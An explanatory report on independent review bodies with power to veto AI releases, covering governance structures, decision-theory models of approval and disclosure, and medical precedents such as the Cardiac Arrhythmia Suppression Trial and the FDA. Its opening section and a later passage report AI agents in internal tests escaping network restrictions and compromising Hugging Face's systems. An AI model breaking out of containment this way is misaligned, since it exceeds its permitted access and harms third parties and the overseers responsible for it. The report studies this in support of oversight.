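# Independent review bodies with power to reject an AI developer's releases and acquisitions

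## What an independent review body is and how it differs from a board or a committee

An independent review body is a group of people who judge a company's decisions and whom the company's managers cannot choose, pay or remove at will. Medicine has used such bodies for decades, but in artificial intelligence (AI) they are still mostly a proposal. An AI review body would have the power to reject a developer's release of a new model. The developer's own staff would have run the safety tests and would hold the results, and the body might have to decide after seeing only some of them.

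Should an independent review body have the power to stop an AI developer's release? The same question comes up when a developer wants to buy another company or sell itself, since new owners may care less about safety than the old ones did. Boards of directors, safety committees and outside testers each do part of this job, so people can easily assume that someone does all of it.

### The decision and the evidence

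Deployment means making a model available for use. It is called a release when the users are outside the company, and internal deployment when they are the developer's own staff or software agents working for them. A reviewer who looks only at releases will miss problems that begin in internal use or testing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

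Many developers have a safety framework, the general term for written rules on these decisions. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines one as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve developers had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached this threshold until its safeguards sufficiently minimise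 the risk of severe harm.

Someone must still judge whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI describes the first as a holistic judgement on all the available evidence, and the second relies on judgement almost as much. Most of the evidence for both comes from the developer, which creates an information gap between what the developer knows about a model's risks and what the reviewer knows.

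Developers also have incomplete information. In the 2026 incident, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until after an audit in July. A reviewer relying on the company's own account would have found out at least two months late.

### Five kinds of reviewer

A board of directors is legally responsible for running a company, and it appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. A board committee is a small group of directors assigned a task by the board, such as overseeing safety. An internal safety advisory group consists of employees who read the test results and make recommendations to management. An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the models or examines the developer's safety claims, usually by agreement with the developer. The table compares the usual form of these four with that of an independent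 review body, though individual companies vary.

| Reviewer | Who appoints and removes the members | Whom they owe a duty to | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Shareholders as a rule; at some developers a nonprofit or a trust | The company and its shareholders, plus a public mission if the company has adopted one | In principle everything; in practice mostly what management reports | Advise, delay, attach conditions, reject |
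| Board committee | The board, from among its own directors | The same as the board | What it asks management to report | Advise; anything further only if the board delegates it |
| Internal safety advisory group | Management | Their employer | Most of the test results | Advise |
| External evaluator | The evaluator picks its staff; the developer picks the evaluator | Their own organisation, within its contract with the developer | What the developer agrees to share | Advise, and publish if the contract allows it |
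| Independent review body | Anyone except the developer's management, with removal only for cause | The purpose in its charter, contract or founding law | What that charter, contract or law entitles it to | Any of the four, depending on its charter |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a good example of the internal kind. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair. The group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones. Leadership makes the decision, and may do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can call for reports, and the board can reverse leadership's decision. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy new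 laws in California and the European Union, but still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Under the newer framework, OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts.

### Why a board is a different thing

On paper, the board of directors is the strongest of the five reviewers because it can reject any release and dismiss the chief executive who proposed it. It is therefore not obvious why anyone would want another body.

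An independent review body differs from a board mostly because directors have other responsibilities. They set strategy, oversee fundraising and answer for the company's survival. A director who votes against a release is also voting against revenue, and against a chief executive whom the board chose and has to keep working with. Directors are supposed to weigh safety against all of these concerns. A reviewer only has to decide whether a release is safe enough, and a properly independent reviewer keeps the job whatever they decide.

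Directors also know less about the company than their legal position suggests. Many work part-time and rely on what management tells them, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), an early statement of the idea of a separate reviewer. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes a related problem at OpenAI. The board relied on the Safety Advisory Group for the information it needed to act as a counterweight to the chief executive, but the chief executive controlled who sat on the group. If the group decided that a risk was not a real problem, the board might have had no reason to look further.

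Independence does not make a single-purpose reviewer wiser than a board. It removes the commercial bias toward approval, but it may also bias reviewers toward rejection, because they never answer for lost revenue or for the good that a delayed model would have done.

Proposals for making a reviewer independent focus on protecting its members' jobs and its funding. Caputo draws on the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms, can be removed only for cause, and do not depend on Congress for their budget. He proposes milder protections for OpenAI's group, in which the board would ratify appointments, members could not be removed at will, and the money would come from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, and published,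 reasoned decisions. They sit on Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, so they are recommending something close to their own institution. But Caputo started from government agencies and reached similar recommendations, which is some evidence that theirs reflect more than loyalty to the Oversight Board. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a simple test of independence, which is to ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

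### From advice to rejection

A reviewer can have four levels of power over a developer's decisions. The weakest is advice, which the developer may ignore, though ignoring it is harder if the developer has to reply in public. A reviewer with the power to delay can hold up a release while asking for more tests, but the developer still makes the final decision. A reviewer who can attach conditions may allow the release only with, for example, closer monitoring or a smaller group of customers. The strongest power is rejection, which lets the reviewer block the decision.

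The powers to delay, set conditions and reject overlap. A delay without a time limit has the same effect as a rejection, and so does a condition that nobody can meet. OpenAI evidently anticipated this, because it specified that the Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster". The default rule, meaning what happens if the reviewer does nothing, is therefore important. If the release goes ahead by default, a developer can get it through by being slow with its documents, whereas making the release wait gives the developer a reason to hand them over.

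Rosenbacke and colleagues base their sequence of escalating powers on bank supervision. A bank supervisor starts with a question, then moves to a warning, then an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. Supervisors do nearly all their work through the milder steps, which get results because the bank knows what comes next. An evaluator who can only publish has no stronger step to take. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees, which narrows the information gap but does not add to their powers. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that they could find no AI laboratory that had described anyone outside the company who can stop anything.

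*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) comes close to arguing that a power to reject is enough. It argues that ethical knowledge without authority to refuse leads to military or abusive use, and that ethical knowledge combined with a legally protected veto and a credible warning prevents it. The veto would cover transfer and deployment but not research and publication. The first claim is plausible, but the second assumes that whoever holds the veto will use it, and banking offers a counterexample. As Rosenbacke and colleagues note, the Swiss supervisor FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns about the bank for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

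### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues wrote for companies that might voluntarily set up a reviewer. They use the term "ethics board" for anything from a committee of employees to a separate legal entity, so it includes both internal advisory groups and independent review bodies. They break the design into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

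An ethics board could oversee releases, support risk assessments, review the company's risk management, or act as a contact for whistleblowers. It could also advise the directors, including on acquisitions. A merger or a new investor can shift a company's focus from its mission towards profit, so Schuett and colleagues suggest that a temporary committee could advise on such a deal.

Most of the other differences depend on legal structure. An internal board has contacts inside the company and gets information easily, but senior management can disband it. An external board can bind the company through a contract and speak more freely, but it sees only public information and what the company chooses to share. A more independent board is therefore less well informed unless its contract guarantees access to information. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to agree to such a strong contract.

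One proposal would have a special committee choose the review board's first members, who would then choose their successors. Members could not be removed for the substance of a decision. Two earlier boards had failed. Google closed an advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests about its membership. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned after the company announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. Resigning in public is close to the strongest action an advisory board can take.

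Binding decisions would be stronger, but a company could still defy them. If the board is external, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, and a rich developer might decide to pay the damages. The contract might also let the directors override the board, for instance if they can reach the same majority. When Schuett and colleagues wrote their paper, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board whose decisions could bind a company.

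A review body's resources are money and information. A company that pays its reviewers directly can use the money as leverage, so it is safer to fund them several years in advance through a trust. Access to information is harder to secure. The company can withhold information, send it late, or bury the important part in a long document, and the best available remedy is to cross-check several sources, including internal auditors and a few trusted employees. Schuett and colleagues saw the arrangement as one extra layer of defence, a much more modest role than the one *Dial E* proposes.

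### What developers have put in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2026), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI, examines how much of this appears in twelve developers' frameworks. It scores them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that the framework has nothing on the point, and 100% means that it meets the highest standard. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another for everything else, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

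The median of the twelve frameworks scored 18% overall, and the highest, Anthropic's, scored 34%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer, a senior person whose only job is risk, was 0%, and eight frameworks showed no sign of one. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment decisions, although the scorers couldn't tell whether the officer's role is to make decisions or to challenge them. Three developers received credit for oversight by a board-level risk committee. OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored 90% each, while Anthropic scored 25% because its board receives the safety reports but has no designated risk committee. All twelve frameworks scored 0% on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

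These numbers measure only what companies have written in their frameworks. A company may have a capable risk officer whom its framework never mentions, or a committee that looks good in the framework but never meets. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, and SaferAI had helped to write one of the frameworks it scored, from the Emirati company G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues read. Omissions from a framework still matter, because outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written down.

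Developers did much better on rules for the go/no-go decision itself, where ten of the twelve scored 50% or more. According to passages collected by METR, the chief scientist makes that decision at Cohere, executive officers or their delegates at Microsoft, senior leadership at Amazon, and a leadership team at Meta. Naver is the exception, because its board or the board's risk committee makes the final decision. European rules don't push the others to change. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assign oversight of the gravest risks to the board or to "another suitable independent body", so a developer can comply by naming its own board.

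## When a reviewer with partial information should be able to refuse

An outside reviewer knows less than the developer, which is a good reason to hesitate before giving it the power to reject. But the developer profits from the release and may pay for only part of any harm. Whether the reviewer should be able to overrule the developer depends on how much each knows and how bad a mistake would be.

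### The approval rule

Suppose a model is either safe or dangerous. Releasing a safe model brings a benefit B, releasing a dangerous one does harm H, and rejecting a model is worth nothing either way. After reading the evidence, the reviewer puts the probability of danger at q. Releasing the model then has an expected value of

(1 − q) × B − q × H

Approval has positive expected value only if q, the probability that the model is harmful, is below B/(B + H), where B is the benefit if the model is safe and H is the harm if it isn't. The reviewer should approve below that cutoff and reject above it. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the cutoff is 50%. If the harm would be 20 times as large, the cutoff falls to 4.8%, so a reviewer who thinks a model is 95% likely to be safe should still reject it. At 40 times, the cutoff is 2.4%.

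Counting rejection as zero is a simplification that can overstate how much harm rejection prevents. A rejected model can still do damage inside the company, and a competitor may release something similar a month later.

Suppose B is 1 and 5% of the models that developers submit are dangerous. (Nobody knows the real figure.) A strong reviewer has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 950 are safe and 855 of those pass, while 50 are dangerous and 10 of those pass. After a pass, q is therefore 10/865, or about 1.2%. A weak reviewer sees less of the evidence and catches only 30% of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms. Then 35 dangerous models pass, and q is 35/890, or about 3.9%.

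| | Strong reviewer | Weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger after a pass | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Probability of danger after a fail | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| Value per model of approving on a pass, H = 20 (cutoff 4.8%) | 0.655 | 0.155 |
| Value per model of approving on a pass, H = 40 (cutoff 2.4%) | 0.455 | −0.545 |
| Values of H at which the test should affect the decision | 2.4 to 85.5 | 6.3 to 24.4 |

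At H = 20, both reviewers are useful. Releasing every model untested would be worth −0.05 per model and rejecting every model would be worth 0, so even the weak reviewer's 0.155 is an improvement. At H = 40, the strong reviewer still helps, but q doesn't fall below the cutoff even when a model passes the weak reviewer's test, so the weak reviewer should reject every model.

A reviewer who rejects everything is no better than a ban. A ban may be worth having, since releasing every model at H = 40 would result in a loss of 1.05 per model, but it doesn't require a panel of experts. A reviewer adds value by distinguishing between models, so the power to reject is worth about as much as the information the reviewer uses to decide.

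Weak information is also no help when the stakes are low. At H = 5 the cutoff is 16.7%, and the weak reviewer should approve even the models that fail, because the chance of danger is still only 13.6%. Better access to evidence widens the range of cases in which a reviewer is useful, and so does a lower starting risk. If only 2% of submitted models were dangerous, a pass from the weak reviewer would leave q at 1.6%, and the reviewer would then be useful at H = 40.

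### A biased expert or an ignorant judge

If a weak reviewer doesn't decide whether to allow a release, a developer who has run the strong test often makes the decision. Suppose this developer gets all the benefit of the release but bears only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers.

At H = 20, the developer counts the harm as 2, so it releases any model with less than a 33% chance of being dangerous. That includes models that fail its own test, since only 29.6% of those are dangerous. The public then gets −0.05 per model. It would get 0.155 if a weak reviewer could reject releases, so in this case the reviewer should have that power even though it knows less than the developer.

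At H = 40, the same developer counts the harm as 4, and its cutoff drops to 20%. It now holds back the failures voluntarily, and leaving the decision to the developer is worth 0.455 per model. A weak reviewer who rejects everything would lose that value.

The case for giving a poorly informed reviewer the power to reject is strongest when the developer has so little to lose that it won't act on its own test results. But outsiders will struggle to tell how much of the harm a developer expects to bear. It would be much better if the reviewer could see the developer's results.

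### Forcing disclosure

A reviewer who can reject may be able to get results that developers would otherwise withhold by being suspicious of silence. Suppose developers can withhold results but can't falsify them. Three developers have results that put the danger of their models at 1%, 3% and 10%, and the reviewer assumes that any silent developer's model has the average danger, 4.7%. The first developer discloses, because 1% looks better than 4.7%. The average for the two remaining developers is now 6.5%, so the second discloses too. Only the worst developer has any reason to stay silent, so the reviewer can infer that its model is the most dangerous.

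*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows that when a buyer assumes that whatever a salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, the salesman can do no better than to disclose everything relevant. As Milgrom acknowledges, the argument is essentially Grossman's, whose *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* came out the same year. The equivalent for a reviewer of AI releases is to reject any release with an important gap in its file. A reviewer who can only advise can be just as suspicious, but the developer loses much less by withholding information.

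Milgrom points out that the proof needs a strong assumption. The buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". If a reviewer can't verify that statement from a developer, it can't tell a withheld result from a test the developer never ran.

For example, suppose a developer may run the strong test five times, with independent errors, and report only a pass. A dangerous model then has a 67% chance of passing at least once, compared with 20% on a single run. After a reported pass, q is 3.4%, nearly as high as after the weak test. A reviewer who thinks the developer ran the test once will believe that q is 1.2% and approve the model at H = 40, when they should reject it. A log of every test, kept by someone other than the developer, would prevent this mistake.

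Too much evidence is also a problem. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported, so they aren't fooled, but they know less than they could. A review body with a small staff and thousands of pages to read is in much the same position.

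A reviewer also can't use suspicion to get information the developer doesn't have. If OpenAI had disclosed everything in May 2026, before it understood what its agents were doing, a reviewer would have received puzzling network logs.

### Letting the developer choose the test

Even complete honesty isn't enough if the developer designs the tests. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate and must report the full outcome to a judge. The example applies equally well to a developer and a reviewer.

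Suppose 30% of models are safe and the reviewer approves any model at least 50% likely to be safe. With no evidence, the reviewer rejects everything. With a perfect test, the reviewer approves the 30% that are safe. The developer can get more models approved with a less accurate test, one that passes every safe model and three in seven of the dangerous ones. Out of 100 models, all 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 dangerous ones pass. A model that passes is exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the reviewer approves all 60, including the 30 dangerous ones.

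Nobody has lied, and the reviewer knows how the test works. Approving is still the best response to each result. But a reviewer with a 50% standard gives equal weight to the benefit of a good approval and the harm of a bad one, so the 30 good approvals and the 30 bad ones cancel out. The reviewer does no better than by rejecting everything. All the rejected models were dangerous, so anyone who checked only the rejections would think the process was working perfectly.

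The developer could do the same with the earlier numbers. At H = 40 and a 5% starting risk, its ideal test would pass every safe model and 47.5% of the dangerous ones. The reviewer would approve 97% of all models and again be no better off than under a ban. Real developers can't tune a test this finely, but they choose what to test, how hard to try to bring out a dangerous ability, and when to stop.

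### Who should control the testing

The obvious solution is to let the reviewer demand more tests. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) worked out when that helps, with new drugs as their main application. In their model, a company pays for research bit by bit, and everyone can see the results as they arrive. The company gains from approval whether or not the product is good. It can apply for approval, continue the research or give up. The three arrangements they compare differ in control over the evidence, and the reviewer can refuse in all of them.

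Under company control, the company applies once and the reviewer must say yes or no. The company stops its research as soon as the evidence reaches the reviewer's cutoff. If research costs nothing and nobody minds waiting, the result is the same as in the prosecutor example, even though the company never committed to a test in advance.

A reviewer who can keep asking for more evidence will ask for a lot, because the company pays for it. Companies anticipate this and give up sooner on products with poor early results, including some good ones. A third option is for the reviewer to commit to a standard in advance. The best such standard is stricter than the bare cutoff but more lenient than what an open-ended reviewer would demand. Henry and Ottaviani show that both the company and the reviewer do at least as well under a fixed standard as under open-ended demands.

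Whether a fixed standard or company control works better depends on how much research and delay cost. If they cost nothing, a fixed standard eliminates both kinds of error, while company control lets through too many bad products. If they cost enough, company control is better overall, because the reviewer ignores the company's costs and profits and sets the standard too high. Too many good products then arrive late or never.

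AI releases could fall on either side. Testing a model for catastrophic abilities is expensive, but much less so than the harm it is meant to prevent, which favours a fixed standard. For milder risks, a long review could easily cost more than it saves. The harder problem is writing the standard down. Capability thresholds are an attempt, but they leave a lot to judgement, and developers can revise them. A reviewer who can't say in advance what would satisfy them will tend to make open-ended demands, which is the one arrangement that Henry and Ottaviani can rule out.

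### What each default rule does

The default rule affects both the decisions that a reviewer never gets round to making and the evidence that a developer bothers to produce.

A strong reviewer might have time to finish only 60% of reviews before the deadline. At H = 40, an unreviewed release is worth −1.05 on average. If unreviewed releases go ahead by default, the whole system is worth −0.15 per model, which is worse than a ban. If they wait, it is worth 0.27. At H = 10, an unreviewed release is worth 0.45 on average, so going ahead by default is better, yielding 0.63 per model compared with 0.45 for waiting. On these numbers, the default should be whatever the reviewer would choose with no evidence.

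The answer also depends on how the rule affects the evidence a developer produces. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a developer can gain by producing evidence only if the reviewer wouldn't otherwise approve. In Henry and Ottaviani's version, a reviewer who is confident enough at the start approves at once, and the company does no research. A rule that lets releases go ahead by default similarly discourages testing, because new evidence can only hurt the developer. Making releases wait for approval gives the developer a reason to test, though perhaps only until the results are just good enough to get it.

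Holding a release until the reviewer approves it makes sense for models that might be very dangerous, even if most of them turn out to be safe. But this default lets a reviewer block a release by doing nothing, without having to defend a refusal. Requiring a reasoned decision by a set date, and letting the reviewer extend the deadline only by naming the missing evidence, would limit that. For a minor update to a model already in use, it is probably better to let the release proceed unless the reviewer objects.

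### Whether review without a veto changes anything

All of this assumes that the power to reject makes a difference. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* uses a toy model in its appendix to argue that it does. In the model, the share of harm that review prevents is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how thoroughly people document the risks, how far anyone can enforce responsibility, and how much restraint the actors show.

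Without a veto, enforceability shrinks as more actors share responsibility. With the default values and six actors, enforceability is 0.13. Competition reduces restraint to 0.15. At these values, review prevents only about 2% of the harm, even if the documentation is perfect.

The toy model represents a veto by setting enforceability to 1 and restraint to whatever level the veto enforces. An enforced level of 0.8 therefore means that review prevents 80% of the harm. This large apparent improvement follows directly from the assumptions. If a veto holder never refuses anything, much as FINMA never used its strongest powers against Credit Suisse, the enforced level is 0 and review prevents no harm. If enforceability were only 0.3, to match a reviewer who catches 30% of dangerous models, an enforced level of 0.8 would prevent only 24% of the harm.

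A defender could fairly reply that 24% is still far more than 2%, although the 2% is also an assumption. The historical examples in *Dial E* are better evidence than its equations. Ethics boards for research on human subjects can stop a study before it begins, and abuses on the scale of the Tuskegee syphilis study have become rare since the United States required such boards. Other things changed over the same period, so we can't attribute the decline entirely to the boards.

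The nuclear example suggests that review without a veto can matter a good deal if somebody else has the power to respond, which is a different conclusion from the one *Dial E* draws. Nine states have nuclear weapons, where some forecasts had expected 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s. The paper's appendix treats the International Atomic Energy Agency as a veto holder, but the agency can't impose sanctions. It inspects sites, tracks nuclear material and refers violations to the UN Security Council, so its main contribution is information that others can act on.

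### How a veto affects appointments

Giving a safety adviser more power also changes who gets the job. A company may be happy to have a stubborn and very knowledgeable adviser whom it can ignore. If the adviser could block a release, the company would have a strong reason to appoint someone more agreeable or less knowledgeable. The right comparison is therefore between an expert without a veto and a weaker adviser with one.

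Using the earlier numbers, suppose the expert has the strong test and the developer follows their advice on half of the models that fail. At H = 20, the expert is worth 0.30 per model, about twice as much as a weak reviewer with a veto. At H = 40, the failing models that the developer releases anyway do so much harm that the expert is worth −0.30, which is worse than a weak reviewer who rejects everything. The objection is therefore serious for moderate risks but becomes weaker as the harm grows.

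The best reply to this objection is to stop management from appointing the reviewer. The objection applies fully to an internal group like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but much less to an independent review body. Some of the problem remains because a government or a trust also has interests, and developers will lobby whoever makes the choice. But advisers have the same problem in a milder form, since a company that dislikes criticism will avoid appointing a sharp critic even to a post with no power.

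### Several vetoes

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why giving several reviewers a veto might not be safer than giving one to a single reviewer. They mainly discuss groups in which any member can take some action alone, such as publishing dangerous research. Everyone wants what is best overall, but their estimates of the action's value contain random errors. The member with the most optimistic estimate acts, so the group acts too often. When any member can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group blocks too often. They give the vetoes cast by the Security Council's five permanent members as an example, though national interests explain some of them.

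Suppose a release would be beneficial and the typical error in each reviewer's estimate is as large as the benefit. A single reviewer will wrongly judge the release harmful about 16% of the time. If five reviewers each have a veto, there is a 58% chance that at least one will block it.

Blocking too much isn't always worse than blocking too little, however. Give three reviewers the strong test from earlier, with independent errors and a 5% starting risk:

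| Who can stop a release | Value per model, H = 20 | Value per model, H = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.655 | 0.455 |
| Any one of three reviewers | 0.685 | 0.677 |
| A majority of three reviewers | 0.819 | 0.715 |

Giving three reviewers a veto each works better than giving one reviewer a veto, because a dangerous model must then pass three reviews. A majority vote uses the same information and stops fewer safe models, so it works better still unless H exceeds about 48, when separate vetoes are better. Assuming that reviewers' errors are independent overstates the benefit of both three-reviewer arrangements. Reviewers who all rely on the developer's evidence will tend to miss the same dangers, but their false alarms may still differ, in which case extra vetoes would mostly add false alarms.

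Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing information, deferring to a majority, or giving one member the decision. They also consider having each member correct for the problem privately, by asking what it would mean if their own estimate were the most extreme in the group. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this further. A veto changes the outcome only when everyone else would approve, and their approval is evidence of safety. In the post's example, 15 people must each decide whether to act alone, and each person's impression is 75% accurate. A rational person with a favourable impression acts only about 15% of the time. By symmetry, a rational veto holder who had doubts in such a group would usually not use the veto.

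Adding reviewers with veto power could lead to more releases of dangerous AI systems. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied juries that must be unanimous to convict, which gives every juror a veto over conviction. Jurors who reason strategically may vote to convict against their own evidence, because their vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. Unanimity can then produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may convict more innocent people. By analogy, each AI reviewer could approve a release despite their own concerns, because they trust the others to have spotted any problem.

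People do sometimes behave this way. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put volunteers in groups of three or six and found that, under unanimity, a large fraction voted to convict when their private information suggested innocence. Group decisions fitted the theory less well. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replied that real jurors talk to each other before voting and that a hung jury leads to a mistrial rather than an acquittal. Both points apply to reviewers, who can share their doubts and send a model back for more tests. This favours one body that deliberates together over several that each see a file and hold a separate veto.

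Some arguments still favour the lone objector. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that a bias towards acting alone can be useful where another force pushes the opposite way. Commercial pressure is such a force in AI, and a review process that leans towards refusal might partly correct for it. How far it should lean depends on H, which reviewers will also disagree about.

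The original form of the unilateralist's curse applies to the developers themselves. If five companies could each release a harmful kind of model, and each independently has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one releases it is 58%. A perfect reviewer at one of the five would reduce that only to 50%.

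## Review bodies in medicine that refuse or stop work on confidential data

Medicine has long relied on reviewers who judge confidential evidence from people with a stake in the result. Research ethics boards decide whether a study on people may begin, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug. Data monitoring committees watch the results of a drug trial while it is running, and of the three they see the most during the trial but have the least formal power.

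### Data monitoring committees

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. A data monitoring committee is a small group of experts, sometimes only three, who can find out. Ideally, a statistician with no other role in the trial compares the groups at intervals and shows the committee the results. The sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) normally doesn't see them. The FDA explains in its 2006 guidance that sponsors who know the early results might change the trial in ways that bias it. FDA staff generally don't look at the early results either.

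This reverses the usual information gap, because the reviewer knows more than the developer. But the committee can only recommend that the sponsor stop the trial or change it, for example by lowering the dose. The sponsor makes the final decision to end a trial, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring* (2024), a law firm's summary of draft guidance meant to replace the 2006 version. The sponsor also usually helps choose the committee's members, so the committee isn't fully independent.

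Sponsors still have good reasons to follow the committee's advice. They know less than the committee does, and may have to explain overruling it to a more powerful body. The FDA's draft asks sponsors to report any recommendation that concerns safety. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC* describes a bowel-cancer trial whose leaders must tell an ethics committee whenever they depart from the monitoring committee's advice.

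One example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, sponsored by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress the extra beats, in the belief that this would save lives. The trial tested whether it did, using those two drugs and a third, moricizine.

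In *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, DeMets and Friedman report that the monitoring board first met in March 1987, three months before the first patients enrolled. The investigators had designed the trial to detect a benefit. The board asked for stronger evidence of benefit than the investigators had planned and added a threshold for harm, which it didn't expect to need.

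In September 1988 the board looked at early results with the two groups identified only by code. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The board chose not to find out which group was taking the drugs. The deaths were only about 5% of the number the board expected by the end of the trial, so it made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months.

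In hindsight, the difference in reported deaths had already crossed the threshold for harm. But clinics had been slow to report some deaths, and a complete count at the time would have been 10 against 22, a difference below the threshold. If the board had stopped the trial in September, its evidence for doing so would have weakened almost immediately.

The gap then widened. The trial's coordinating centre alerted the sponsor in January 1989, and the sponsor saw the uncoded results in February, more than two weeks before the board did. The sponsor evidently had more access to the results than the FDA's later guidance recommends. The board learned in March which group was which, and asked for a check of the codes and a search for unreported deaths. In April it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, and on the same day it told the sponsor, which had the formal authority to stop that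 part of the trial.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking either drug (7.7%) had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the drugs when the news came out. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describes the anger of doctors who learned of the danger after their patients had heard about it on television.

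The board had too little evidence to judge moricizine, so that part of the trial continued under a new design. Until then, every patient had taken a real drug for the first few weeks, so the trial could not show whether starting treatment was itself dangerous. Under the new design, some patients took a placebo from the first day. By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine had died suddenly during the first two weeks, compared with 3 on the placebo, and the board recommended stopping moricizine too.

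Few trials stop early for harm. Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues (2008), in *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, searched eight leading medical journals and found 586 trials that reported plans to examine results early, most of them with a monitoring committee. Of these, 22 (just under 4%) stopped early for harm, 53 because the treatment was clearly working, and 28 because they had little chance of a useful answer. More than three-quarters ran to their planned end or beyond. The actual share that stop for harm may be higher because many trials that end early are never published.

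The trial's sponsor was a public agency with no drug to sell, so it had little reason to resist the advice. An AI developer would be under much more pressure to ignore similar advice. It could still copy part of the arrangement by having an outside group run certain final tests and keep the results from management until the group had made its recommendation. This wouldn't work for most safety testing, because engineers need the results to fix the model.

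### The drug regulator

Unlike monitoring committees, the FDA can block a new drug, because companies now need its approval to sell one in the United States. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI regulation that draws on the history of drugs and aircraft, describes an earlier rule that Congress passed after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937. Companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the FDA didn't object within 60 days.

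Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, worked around that rule in the early 1960s when she reviewed thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA more time for reviews, required evidence that drugs were effective as well as safe, and barred the sale of new drugs until the agency approved them.

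The company produces nearly all the evidence, but it must submit more than a summary. The federal rule on applications, eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, generally requires tables of patient data, case report forms and samples of the drug. FDA staff can therefore redo the company's analysis. They also see the plans for many trials before there are any results. The FDA's drug centre received about 12,300 trial protocols in 2025, according to *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). Once a company has filed a protocol, it is much harder to hide the trial later.

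The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, 39 of them in the first round of review, and sent 19 rejection letters covering 18 novel drugs. Among a broader set of applications, those filed in the 2024 fiscal year, the FDA approved 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard ones in the first round, according to preliminary figures in its *Performance Report to Congress*.
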